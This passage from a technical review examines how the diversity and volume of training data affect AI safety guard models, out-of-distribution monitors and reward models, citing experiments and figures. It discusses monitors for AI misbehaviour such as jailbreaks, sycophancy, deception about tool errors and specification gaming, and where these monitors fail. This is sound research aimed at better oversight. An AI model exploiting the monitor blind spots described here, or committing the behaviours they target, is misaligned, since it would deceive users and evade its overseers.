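The experiment does not directly compare diversity with example count, because no condition added the same number of conversations from the original source. It seems unlikely that another 9,000 conversations built from HH-RLHF prompts would have done as well. The guards already had 85,164 of them, and in Sreedhar and colleagues' experiment, tens of thousands of WildGuard examples beyond the first 5,000 barely improved F1.

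Example count is harder to rule out as the reason six types worked better than one. Adding a single type supplied between 583 and 2,203 conversations, so the all-but-one guards had several times as many examples of new failures as well as more types. Comparing a guard trained on about 1,500 conversations from six types with one trained on 1,500 from a single type would separate the effect of example count from that of variety.

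The single additions provide some indirect evidence, because the size of an added set was a poor predictor of how much it helped. On Gemma 2 9B, adding the 583 jailbreaks raised average recall on the other six types by 7.0 points, while adding the 2,203 sycophantic conversations raised it by only 0.7. Jailbreaks also helped more than sycophancy on four of the other five base models. On Gemma 2 27B, however, adding jailbreaks lowered average recall by 0.5 points and adding sycophancy raised it by 6.9, so the most useful addition for one model may not be the most useful for another.

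Another problem is that every added conversation was unsafe. The test sets contain no harmless tool use or harmless written reasoning, so a guard that learned to treat either format as suspicious would gain recall without raising its measured false positive rate. Single-class datasets allow the same shortcut in jailbreak detection. The shortcut can't explain all of the improvement, since a guard that flagged every tool call would have caught far more than 41% of the hidden ones. But the two types that look most like ordinary conversation, sycophancy and controlling behaviour, gained only 8 and 6 points on Gemma 2 9B. Testing the all-but-one guards on harmless tool use would show how much of their improvement comes from recognising the format.

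Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report a less encouraging result with a much larger training set in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 153,581 examples, focusing on misbehaviour that is relatively easy to produce, and tested it on specification gaming, in which a model exploits a loophole in a task instead of solving it. Fine-tuning raised the share of these cases that the model missed from 49% to 70%.

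Some of that decline may come from a change in how readily the monitor flags any response. Yang, Hu and colleagues used the monitor's yes-or-no verdicts without fixing the false positive rate, and training on the full dataset also reduced false alarms. Training on sycophancy in question answering instead produced a monitor that missed few failures in almost every category but flagged 64% to 93% of benign responses. MOOD fixes the false positive rate, which makes its results easier to interpret. Still, the fine-tuned monitor's failure suggests that training on many easily produced examples of misbehaviour may not prepare a monitor for subtler kinds.

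### Flagging unfamiliar conversations

Feng and colleagues propose combining guard models with out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which measure how different a conversation is from the training data. This approach does not require examples of new failures. The two detectors that helped most use perplexity and Mahalanobis distance.

For perplexity, the researchers trained a language model on the safe training conversations and measured how poorly it predicted the words of a new one. For Mahalanobis distance, they used the guard model's activations h at the last token of a conversation:

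d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the average of these activations over the safe training conversations and Σ is their covariance. A deviation from the average counts for more in a direction where safe conversations vary little. In AdaptiveGuard, Yang and colleagues also measure the distance from the average unsafe prompt and use the smaller of the two distances, so a prompt that resembles known attacks does not count as unfamiliar.

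Feng and colleagues combined the two kinds of monitor by adding a weighted detector score to the guard's score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations. Using both detectors raised the reported average on Gemma 2 9B from 38.8% to 45.7%, and the average over the withheld types alone from 31.3% to 39.2%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen guard with both detectors slightly outperformed a 32-billion-parameter guard without them. On Gemma 2 27B, however, the two detectors together added only 0.4 points to the reported average.

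The detectors helped most with jailbreaks, where recall on Gemma 2 9B rose from 46.3% to 70.0%, above the all-but-one guard's 61.2%. They helped little with deception about tools. When the assistant misreports an error, most of the conversation is still ordinary text, so its average perplexity stays low. Mahalanobis distance alone raised recall on hidden tool calls to 8.5%, but adding perplexity brought it back down to 2.2%.

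On all six base models, the all-but-one guard had higher average recall on withheld types than the guard with both detectors. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the all-but-one guard needs labelled examples of other failures, some of them similar to the withheld type. A team could also combine the two methods, but Feng and colleagues do not report results for this.

OOD detectors can also flag harmless text because it is unfamiliar. To measure this, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The Gemma 2 9B guard alone flagged none of them. Pairing it with the perplexity detector raised the false positive rate to 10.9%, and pairing it with the Mahalanobis detector raised the rate to 98.4%. When the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to the data that define normal text for the Mahalanobis detector, the rate fell to 7.6% and average recall stayed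 at 44.8%.

This repair strongly supports adding a source, since 20 harmless examples in a new language removed more than 90% of the false alarms. But the remaining false-alarm rate is more than seven times the 1% target, and a developer would have to find and add examples of each new kind of harmless text. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* raises a related objection to using these detectors as monitors. It argues that researchers should judge a monitor by whether it discards incorrect predictions, which are not the same as unfamiliar inputs.

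In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones, so that it flags text only for being unfamiliar. On six tests of toxic language, with the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful text, it wrongly flagged 2% to 21% of safe text, while most of the standard out-of-distribution detection methods they tried wrongly flagged more than 90%. Its AUROC barely varied across 14 languages, although its training text was English.

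The multilingual result provides little evidence of how often the detector flags harmless text in those languages. Ganguly and colleagues took the harmful examples in each test from the benchmark and the safe ones from their own held-out corpus, so a detector that flagged everything not written in English would also have scored well on the non-English tests. Adding harmless prompts in each language, as Feng and colleagues did with Swahili, would show whether the detector responds to harm or only to an unfamiliar language.

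## Reward models trained on mixed preference data

Reward models learn from pairs of responses, whereas guard models and probes judge one text at a time. This difference changes what counts as a source and which shortcuts a model can pick up. In the largest experiments, which use tens of millions of pairs, correcting the labels improved accuracy far more than adding uncorrected pairs did.

### Learning from comparisons

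Each training example has a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. The reward model gives each response a score r(x, y), and training minimises the average Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.13. If the scores are equal, it is 0.69, the same as for guessing. If the chosen response scores 2 points lower, it is 2.13. The pairs a model ranks wrongly therefore affect it most, and these include pairs with the wrong label.

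The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so a model could add 5 points to both whenever a prompt comes from a particular dataset without changing the loss. Recognising the dataset is not enough to predict which response won, though it was enough to predict the label in Fomin's single-class datasets. A shortcut in preference data has to involve some difference between the two responses.

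### Prompts, writers, annotators and instructions

Preference datasets with different names can still share prompts, response writers, annotators or labelling instructions. The table shows the mixture that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled from seven public datasets for *Skywork-Reward*.

| Dataset | Pairs | Who wrote the responses | Who compared them |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | People and six language models | People |
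| OffsetBias | 8,504 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | Eight language models | People |
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | One Llama model per dataset | ArmoRM, an older reward model |

ArmoRM selected the preferred response in 73% of these pairs, so a reward model trained on them largely learns ArmoRM's preferences. ArmoRM often rated responses from a small Llama model above those from much larger models, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute to a bias in its ratings. A fifth Magpie dataset, generated by another Llama model, would add a new source of responses but repeat ArmoRM's rating errors.

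The identity of the writer can also become a shortcut. Suppose every pair contains one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model, and annotators prefer the strong model's answer 90% of the time. Let a reward model give w points to any response in the strong model's style and 0 to any other. Training minimises

−0.9 log σ(w) − 0.1 log σ(−w),

which is lowest at w = log 9, or about 2.2. This rule ranks 90% of new pairs from the same two models correctly without checking whether either answer is right. Collecting more such pairs only estimates the 2.2 more precisely.

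Scoring responses by style fails when developers use the reward model to train a single language model, because all of that model's responses have roughly the same style and receive the same score. A reward model can't learn to score this way from pairs in which one model wrote both responses, as in Magpie. OffsetBias goes further by having strong models write polished answers that contain errors and labelling those answers as rejected.

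The number of pairs can overstate how much information a dataset contains. Four responses to one prompt can form six pairs, but each response then appears in three of them. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took only two pairs per question from a dataset with four responses per question, and no response appeared in both pairs.

### Curation against volume

Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared their filtered mixture of about 80,000 pairs with the same seven datasets unfiltered and with an older mixture of about 700,000 pairs from eight other sources. The table gives average accuracy on RewardBench, a popular test of whether reward models prefer the better of two responses.

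| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Older mixture, 700,000 pairs | 86.9% | 88.1% |
| Seven datasets, 378,000 pairs | 91.8% | 92.6% |
| Seven datasets, filtered to 80,000 pairs | 92.5% | 93.8% |

Replacing the older mixture changed the sources, the labels and the number of pairs at once. Most of the gain came from RewardBench's "Chat Hard" category, where the Llama model's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 84.5%. That category and OffsetBias both include responses designed to mislead, so a few thousand closely matched pairs may explain much of the improvement.

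Filtering kept the seven datasets but removed almost four-fifths of the pairs. It favoured pairs with high ArmoRM ratings and cut Magpie's share from about 93% to 73%, so label quality and the balance of sources changed along with the number of examples. The nearly 300,000 removed pairs were unnecessary for a high RewardBench score.

About 5,000 of the filtered mixture's prompts overlapped with RewardBench. Removing the affected pairs raised both models' scores by about half a point, so the overlap does not explain their success. The choice of benchmark is a bigger concern. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, later tested reward models on seven benchmarks. On RewardBench, the 8B model trained on the small mixture scored 93.1, compared with 85.6 for a model trained on the older 700,000 pairs. On the other six, the small-mixture model averaged 65.1 and the model trained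 on the older pairs averaged 65.9. The small-mixture model led on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench, but trailed on the other five. The 0.8-point difference means little because the models come from separate training runs, but the small mixture's large advantage on RewardBench did not extend to most of the other benchmarks.

The 2025 study also includes a comparison with the best single source, which many experiments lack. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public preference collections and another on all of them combined. The combined model averaged 68.9 across the seven benchmarks. Among the models trained on one collection, the best scored 69.4, the median was 65.7 and the worst scored 44.8. The best model's collection was itself a mixture, but the model trained on UltraFeedback, a single dataset, scored 68.8. Combining everything avoided a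 bad choice of dataset but did not improve on the best one, much as Ha and Vo found when they trained truthfulness probes on two datasets.

Matching the training source to the test also affected scores. The reward model trained on 100,000 votes from Arena had the highest score, 69.4, on a test of human preferences drawn from the same platform, but it averaged only 61.7 over the seven benchmarks.

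### Correcting the labels

For the main experiment in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Annotators checked a small share of the labels using search engines and language models. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each of eight rounds, the researchers looked for new pairs that resembled the reward model's mistakes.

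The table gives average benchmark scores from an early version of this process. "Filtered" data exclude pairs whose original label failed the checks, and "corrected" data include many of those pairs with their labels reversed.

| Round | Original labels | Filtered | Filtered and corrected | Filtered without human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 |
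| 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 |

The original and corrected data contain largely the same pairs from the same sources, so most of the 10.8-point difference after eight rounds comes from the labels. Filtering without human guidance recovered only two of those points.

In the next phase, adding 12 million pairs with their original labels produced a reward model no better than the one from the start of the process. Adding curated pairs instead brought the largest gains of the whole process, so more examples helped when their labels were good. The final 8B model, trained on 26 million curated pairs, averaged 85.8. Adding pairs from the 14 million discarded ones, with their labels reversed, raised the average to 88.6, and neither step needed a new source.

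Liu, Zeng and colleagues also varied the labelling procedure while keeping the annotators the same, and found that labels made with better instructions and tools raised the reward model's score several times as much. The annotators worked on three comparable subsets, which had produced reward models within 0.6 points of one another before the experiment. Their labels raised the starting model's score from 71.0 to 71.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on the task and on what the user wanted, and to 74.2 when they followed the full procedure, which included search engines and other tools.

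### Changing the source at a fixed size

Wang, Lin and colleagues made a more controlled comparison of sources. They collected 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, using votes to decide which of two replies was better, and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on each set. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy was 71.7% for StackExchange, 62.8% for Quora and 62.3% for Reddit. Since the number of pairs was the same, StackExchange's nine-point lead must come from the content or the votes.

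A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board averaged 71.6%, almost the same as one trained on the whole site, and did slightly better on a test of human preferences in general conversation. Unless the mathematics set was much larger than the others, this suggests that subject variety added very little, while the choice of forum mattered a great deal. Natarajan and colleagues similarly found that changing the facts in the training statements barely affected the performance of deception probes. The comparison does not include a mixture of the three forums, so it cannot show whether combining them would have beaten StackExchange alone.

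A simulated robotics experiment lets us compare the effect of adding sources with that of adding examples. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs of robot movements involving a large cube and a small one. The correct movement always handled the larger cube. In training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others. They then swapped the colours, so a reward model that had learned to rely on colour would score the wrong movement higher.

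One experiment varied the number of tasks, and another varied the number of pairs per task. Both happen to include a condition with 4,000 pairs in total, spread over two tasks in one experiment and four in the other. The table shows accuracy with swapped colours on the two tasks common to both. Some models also received a stated reason for each preference, such as "the cube is larger".

| Reward model and test task | 2 tasks, 1,000 pairs each | 2 tasks, 2,000 pairs each | 4 tasks, 1,000 pairs each |
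|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasons, picking up | 60.0% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| Without reasons, placing | 82.0% | 76.7% | 84.0% |
| With reasons, picking up | 82.0% | 91.3% | 77.3% |
| With reasons, placing | 94.0% | 92.0% | 88.0% |

When the preference data did not include reasons, training on four tasks worked better than training on two with the same total number of pairs, by 1.4 points for picking up and 7.3 for placing. When the data included reasons, two tasks with more pairs each worked better, by 14 points for picking up and 4 for placing. This is possibly because variety helps to rule out colour as the reason for a preference, and is less necessary when the data state the reason. However, the figures are averages of only three training runs, and Hwang and colleagues did not design the experiments for this comparison.

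### When more pairs remove a shortcut

More examples from one source can weaken a shortcut only if the source contains counterexamples. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. Forum users tend to prefer longer replies, and the models learned this preference first. Early in training, one model reached 82% accuracy on pairs where the longer reply had won but only 57% where the shorter one had. With more pairs, its accuracy kept rising where the shorter reply had won and did not fall where the longer one had. StackExchange contains plenty of good short replies, so additional pairs provided more evidence against the shortcut.

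Only the number of examples changed in this experiment, and its effect depended on the kind of test. On adversarial tests, where a well-written response contains an error or misses the point, loss fell steadily with more data for models of every size. On tests with a correct answer, such as mathematics and programming, the 72B model kept improving with more data, the 7B model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the 1.5B model did not generalise to any. On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help at any size. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that the judges in some of those tests like long, heavily formatted answers, which the models were learning to value less. After adjusting for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model, but more training data still did not help.

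The robot data contained no counterexamples within a task, since colour and size matched in every training pair. The method of Hwang and colleagues uses the stated reason to supply the missing information. A language model turns the reason into a vector ψ, and the reward model turns a robot's movement into a vector φ. The method extracts the part of φ that points in the direction of the reason,

φ∥ = (φᵀψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ,

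and trains the score from this part to predict the preference. In the version used here, a penalty discourages the rest of φ from distinguishing between the two movements.

Going from 200 to 2,000 pairs per task raised accuracy on picking up from 73.3% to 91.3% with Hwang and colleagues' method and from 57.3% to 69.3% without reasons. They conclude that ordinary reward models soon stop benefiting from more data, while theirs continues to improve. The evidence for this is mixed, because a simpler method that used the same reasons as an additional training signal started at 54.0% and gained 22 points, more than the main method's 18. On placing, the main method peaked at 1,000 pairs per task.

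The clearer benefit of giving reasons is higher accuracy at every dataset size. Training on 200 pairs per task with reasons gave higher accuracy on picking up than training on 2,000 pairs without them, and almost as high accuracy on placing. With 1,000 pairs per task, giving reasons for only a quarter of them raised accuracy on picking up to 78.3%. But the experimenters supplied the reasons, and every reason named the feature that decided the label. People often give incomplete or mistaken reasons, so the benefit could be smaller in practice.

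### Domains missing from training

*Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, an early study by Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), built 69 pairs of training and test datasets and tested reward models on domains absent from their training data. Some models appeared to transfer well. For example, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to judge answers to Python programming questions was 84% accurate on questions about US history.

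To see how much of such a result comes from training, they used a measure called differential elicitation,

(S − Z) / T.

S is accuracy on the test domain after training on a different domain, and T is the best accuracy after training on the test domain or a cleaned version of it. Z is the accuracy of an untrained rule that picks the response to which the base model assigns a higher probability. For example, if S is 84%, T is 90% and Z is 80%, the model reaches 93% of T, but training accounts for only about 4 of those 93 percentage points.

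Clymer and colleagues found that trained reward models also tend to prefer probable text, which partly explains why they transfer so well. More careful tests showed that this preference can mislead them. When an instruction mentioned that the model would receive $100 for disobeying it, reward models often favoured the response that disobeyed, as a person in a story might do for the money. Even the better training methods did no better than chance on six of the 15 hardest transfers.

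Another shortcut may have helped with the easier transfers. ChatGPT wrote the rejected responses in many of the datasets, so a model could learn to recognise deliberately bad ChatGPT answers in one domain and do the same in another. Each model trained on one dataset at a time, so the study shows how far training on a single source transfers but not whether training on several would transfer further.

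Training on more domains can also cause problems. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write a critique before choosing a response. They report accuracy on three parts of RewardBench as they added training domains, apparently one after another.

| Training domains | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
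| Mathematics and code | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Mathematics, code and safety | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Adding safety data raised safety accuracy by 14 points, while training on the other two domains had lowered it by about four. Each new domain also cost some accuracy in mathematics. Su and colleagues explain this by how training updates combine. If g_d is the gradient of the loss on domain d and λ_d is that domain's weight, one training step of size η changes the loss on domain e by approximately

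−η [λ_e ‖g_e‖² + Σ_{d≠e} λ_d (g_e · g_d)].

The first term always lowers the loss, while the others raise it whenever two domains pull the model in opposite directions. Su and colleagues reduced the problem by training a separate specialist for each of the three domains and then teaching one model to imitate them all. The resulting model's average score over eight benchmarks was about 5% higher, in relative terms, than that of a model trained directly on the mixed data. The way developers combine sources can therefore matter even when the sources stay the same.

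A reward model trained on a much larger general dataset can also score worse on safety. Wang, Lin and colleagues trained 7B reward models on three public collections of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 preference pairs. The models scored 72.7%, 69.7% and 62.9% respectively on a test of harmlessness, while accuracy on mathematics rose from 71.0% with the smallest collection to 79.0% with the largest. Because the collections also differ in source, the results do not show that adding pairs lowers the harmlessness score, but they do show that a large preference collection can lack what a safety test requires.

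### Learning how much each pair should count

Developers usually decide by hand which sources to keep. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, instead learned a weight for every pair. They multiplied the loss ℓ on each pair zᵢ by a weight wᵢ that starts at 1, so the reward model's parameters θ minimise

Σ wᵢ ℓ(zᵢ; θ).

After each stretch of training, the researchers measured the model's loss on a small target set of trusted preferences and calculated how that loss would have changed if each training pair had counted slightly more. They then gave more weight to pairs that would have reduced the loss, gave less to pairs that would have increased it, and continued training. They usually repeated the full training run several times.

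The data include about 155,000 human votes from Arena, another 10,000 votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or adversarial users, and labels from Gemini 3 Flash for the same pairs as the human votes. Gemini's labels matched the human votes 68% of the time.

Learned weights gave the largest gain over equal weights when the target differed from the training data. On science, mathematics and programming questions labeled by experts or automatic checks, a model trained on all the human votes with equal weights had a loss of 0.663, barely better than the 0.693 from guessing. Learned weights lowered it to 0.557. The sources, pairs and labels were the same in both cases, so the improvement came entirely from how much influence each pair had.

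Weights also changed whether an additional source was useful. With equal weights, adding 110,000 Gemini-labelled pairs to 45,000 human votes gave no improvement over the human votes alone. With learned weights, the combination did better than either source alone. When the researchers added the flagged votes, the weights for those votes fell during training, which in most cases undid the damage from including them.

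Discarding pairs worked less well, and discarding many of them could be harmful. One standard selection method, when set to keep the most useful tenth of the human votes, produced a loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing. This filtering created a strong pattern that the original data did not have, with the shorter response winning in 81% of the pairs kept, compared with 40% of the full collection. The reward model may have learned that shorter is better, although Driss and colleagues did not test this directly.

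Most of these results measure adaptation to a known target, because the test pairs came from the same source as the target set. A developer needs some trusted examples of the new domain, though perhaps not many. With a fixed number of science and programming pairs, Driss and colleagues got the best results by reserving 250 to learn the weights and training on the rest.

One experiment held out sources by testing the reward model on responses from language models excluded from its training data. The researchers ranked these language models by the reward model's average scores and compared the result with the ranking from human votes. Over nine such tests, the median rank correlation was 0.83 with equal weights and 0.95 with weights learned for ranking. This is encouraging evidence against the writer shortcut, but all the responses and votes came from Arena.

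### From benchmark scores to trained models

A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is useful only if it predicts the quality of the language model trained on its scores. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested whether it does in *Skywork-Reward-V2* by training two language models with each of four reward models. The last two columns of the table give the language models' average scores on four tests of open-ended answers.

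| Reward model | RewardBench | Average of seven benchmarks | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 33.2 | 40.0 |
| 2024 version, 8B | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 | 45.9 |
| 2024 version, 27B | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 49.0 |
| V2, 4B | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 | 50.2 |
| V2, 8B | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 | 52.3 |

The 2024 8B model and the V2 4B model scored almost the same on RewardBench, but the Llama model trained with the 2024 model finished 6.6 points behind the one trained with the V2 model, and slightly below its own score before this training. Ranked by their average over seven benchmarks, the four reward models were in the same order as the language models trained with them. Four reward models are too few to establish a general rule. The prompts used to train the language models also came from the researchers' own pool of preference data, which may have favoured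 the V2 models.

Robotics studies report a closer relationship between reward model accuracy and robot success. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts at three simulated tasks and the success of robots trained with it. Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 in another simulator, using accuracy on unfamiliar data. Both groups measured accuracy on tasks close to those the robots then performed. The responses in a general language model benchmark are less similar to those a particular model will produce in training.

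The best amount of training data can also depend on how developers judge the final answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues had their reward models choose the best of 256 responses from a language model. Results on Arena Hard, where the AI judge is instructed to look for concise answers, kept improving up to about 10 million training pairs. But on Alpaca Eval, whose judge tends to favour longer answers, the 72B reward model did best after 600,000 pairs.

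## Choosing the mix of sources for a safety dataset

Few experiments on safety classifiers and reward models change the number of sources while holding the number of examples fixed. Studies of instruction-following, robots and medical images come closer to this design, and their results can help a team decide what to add to a safety dataset. Several are from 2019 to 2023 and use models that are small by current standards, so the comparisons within each study matter more than the absolute scores.

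### Adding tasks, objects and image datasets

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) collected 1,616 language tasks, each with written instructions, in *Super-NaturalInstructions*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on up to 757 of them and tested it on 119 English tasks from other categories. When they trained on random subsets of the tasks, the score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of tasks doubled. The score stopped improving at 64 examples per task. Training on more tasks could also make up for using a smaller model. A model about a quarter as large scored 48.0 after training on all 757 tasks, almost the same as the 3-billion-parameter model after training on 128 (48.4).

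Both the design and the result resemble those of Liu and colleagues' truthfulness probes. Adding tasks also added examples, but the early levelling-off makes it unlikely that the extra examples caused most of the gain. There are fewer than 757 sources, because several tasks can come from one dataset.

*Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained 76 robot control policies on different combinations of object count and demonstrations per object, then tested each policy on 16 unfamiliar objects in an unfamiliar room. Adding training objects improved performance at every demonstration count, with diminishing returns, and reduced the number of demonstrations needed per object. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) found that performance followed a power law in the number of training objects and environments. When those were held fixed, it found no clear power law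 in the number of demonstrations.

Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, varied the number of whole datasets used for training. They used Meta-Album, a collection of 30 image datasets, three in each of ten domains. They trained their model on one, two or three datasets from each of nine domains and tested it on the tenth. The model receives five labelled images of each of five classes and must classify a new image, so random guessing would be 20% accurate. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three datasets in the held-out domain.

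| Missing domain | 9 training datasets | 18 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large animals | 52.5% | 62.6% | 70.9% |
| Remote sensing | 65.6% | 67.2% | 73.5% |
| Manufacturing | 70.8% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Text recognition | 31.0% | 31.5% | 32.1% |
| Average of all ten | 53.3% | 56.3% | 59.5% |

In their first experiment, the number of images grew with the number of datasets, so Braccaioli and colleagues ran a second one with 27 datasets in three sizes. The middle size had more classes and more images than the smallest, and average accuracy on six outside datasets rose from 49.9% to 65.3%. The largest size had the same classes as the middle one but about 18 times as many images, and accuracy rose only to 65.6%.

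Extra images helped in one domain, manufacturing, where accuracy rose by 11 points when the model trained on the most images. More datasets had barely helped there. Braccaioli and colleagues think that these images differ in simple, low-level features, which a model learns better from many examples. A team should therefore not assume that adding sources always helps more than adding examples.

### Mixtures that fall between their sources

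A mixture of sources can also produce a less robust model than the best single source in it. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) trained versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on six sources that included Flickr, Wikipedia and Reddit. They measured "effective robustness", which compares a model's accuracy on an unusual test, such as sketches of objects, with its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

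No source was best on every test. Training on Shutterstock images gave the best results on sketches, while training on Reddit images gave the highest effective robustness on objects in odd positions and settings. Models trained on 7.5 million images from each of two sources were more robust than models trained on 15 million images from one source and less robust than those trained on 15 million from the other. Training on all 30 million images also gave robustness between the two. Changing the proportions moved robustness smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

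Their simplified mathematical model gives a reason. Let θ be the direction that separates the two classes in the training data, and let θ₁ and θ₂ be the corresponding directions in an ordinary test and an unusual one. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how cleanly the classes separate in each test. If a₁ and a₂ are the two accuracies and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then for large datasets

Φ⁻¹(a₂) / Φ⁻¹(a₁) ≈ [ρ₂ cos(θ₂, θ)] / [ρ₁ cos(θ₁, θ)].

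More examples from the same source raise accuracy on both tests but don't change the relationship between the two accuracies, because the number of examples cancels out of the ratio. Mixing two sources replaces θ with a weighted average of their directions, so the ratio falls between the ratios for the two sources.

Mixing sources may still benefit a deployed classifier, because effective robustness leaves out any gain in overall accuracy. The best source also differed from test to test, so a team that cannot predict which distribution shift it will face may reasonably accept the intermediate robustness of a mix. Nguyen and colleagues advise testing each source separately and taking more examples from the better ones, since sampling at random from every available source did not produce a better dataset.

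### When a second hospital lowers accuracy

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found that adding a source to the training data can make a classifier worse even when the test includes data from that source. They trained classifiers on four public chest X-ray datasets, treating each as a hospital, with nine different labels. They compared training on one hospital with training on two, and tested both classifiers on the same two hospitals. They scored each classifier by its lowest accuracy among four groups, the diseased and healthy patients at each hospital.

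Adding images from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases, or 43%. Keeping the total number of images fixed raised the figure to 51%, so the extra images had offset some of the harm from mixing hospitals.

The cause seems to be a shortcut. For example, 40% of the X-rays in one hospital's dataset show fluid around the lungs, compared with 6% in another's. A classifier trained on both can lower its training error by recognising the hospital and predicting fluid more often for the first. A network could tell some pairs of hospitals apart almost perfectly from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the groups where this shortcut gives the right label and fell for the others.

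Compton and colleagues then removed images, mostly of healthy patients, until the disease was equally common at both hospitals. This improved 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, but only 33 of them then beat training on one hospital. Of the 61 combinations that had helped without balancing, 26 became worse, probably because balancing discarded data. When the total number of images was also fixed, balanced pairs lowered worst-group accuracy in only 16% of cases, apparently compared with a single hospital. If so, equalising how common the disease was reduced the share of harmful cases from half to a sixth, with the same number of images from the same two hospitals.

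Part of the harm from adding a source may come from the decision threshold. Adding a hospital with few diseased patients makes a classifier less likely to predict disease at any hospital, which lowers accuracy on diseased patients even if the classifier ranks patients by risk as well as before. A safety team that sets its threshold separately from training would avoid that part of the harm.

Studies of AI agents show that adding sources can help at first and then hurt. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) trained agents on up to 160 simulated environments, with 256 samples from each. Success in unfamiliar environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 environments and fell to 23.6% with 160, even though training on 160 environments used the most samples. Success in familiar environments also fell. In *EnvFactory* (2026), performance improved more from 50 to 75 environments than from 75 to 85.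 The paper suggests that the later environments overlapped with earlier ones, but the second step also added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first.

### Twenty object categories from one image generator

An older experiment on fake images separates variety in content from variety in origin. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and Owens (2019) trained a detector on real images and fakes from the image generator ProGAN, then tested it on fakes from other generators. Their training data covered up to 20 categories, such as cats and horses, with a separate ProGAN model for each. Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, repeated the work.

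The table gives the average precision over 11 generators, including ProGAN. Average precision is a measure of ranking on which 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. "Augmented" means the researchers randomly blurred and compressed training images.

| Categories | Training images | Original, augmented | Repeat, augmented | Repeat, not augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72,000 | 81.3 | 84.3 | 90.4 |
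| 4 | 144,000 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| 8 | 288,000 | 87.9 | 90.0 | 92.1 |
| 16 | 576,000 | 91.4 | 91.8 | 90.7 |
| 20 | 720,000 | 90.8 | 93.8 | 89.7 |

The number of images grew in step with the number of categories, so either could explain the gains with augmentation. Without augmentation, using ten times as many categories and images brought no improvement. Results on three of the test sets also varied widely between repeated runs, and one of those test sets accounts for about three quarters of the last rise in the repeat.

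Changing the generator had a clearer effect. Frank and Holz trained detectors on the same two categories using fakes from either ProGAN or the newer StyleGAN2. Without augmentation, the ProGAN detector scored 86.4 on average and the StyleGAN2 detector 76.2. They suggest that ProGAN has more in common with the other generators in the test, most of which are older. All 20 categories came from ProGAN, so they are closer to one source than to 20 for a detector that must recognise unfamiliar generators. Similarly, for Natarajan and colleagues' deception probes, changing the subject of the statements hardly mattered but changing the instruction did.

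### Helpful and harmful additions

In the successful experiments, the added data usually varied in the same way as the test data. Robots got better at handling unfamiliar objects when trained on more objects, and models got better at following unfamiliar instructions when trained on more tasks. This suggests that a jailbreak detector that must cope with new attack techniques should be trained on more techniques before more subjects.

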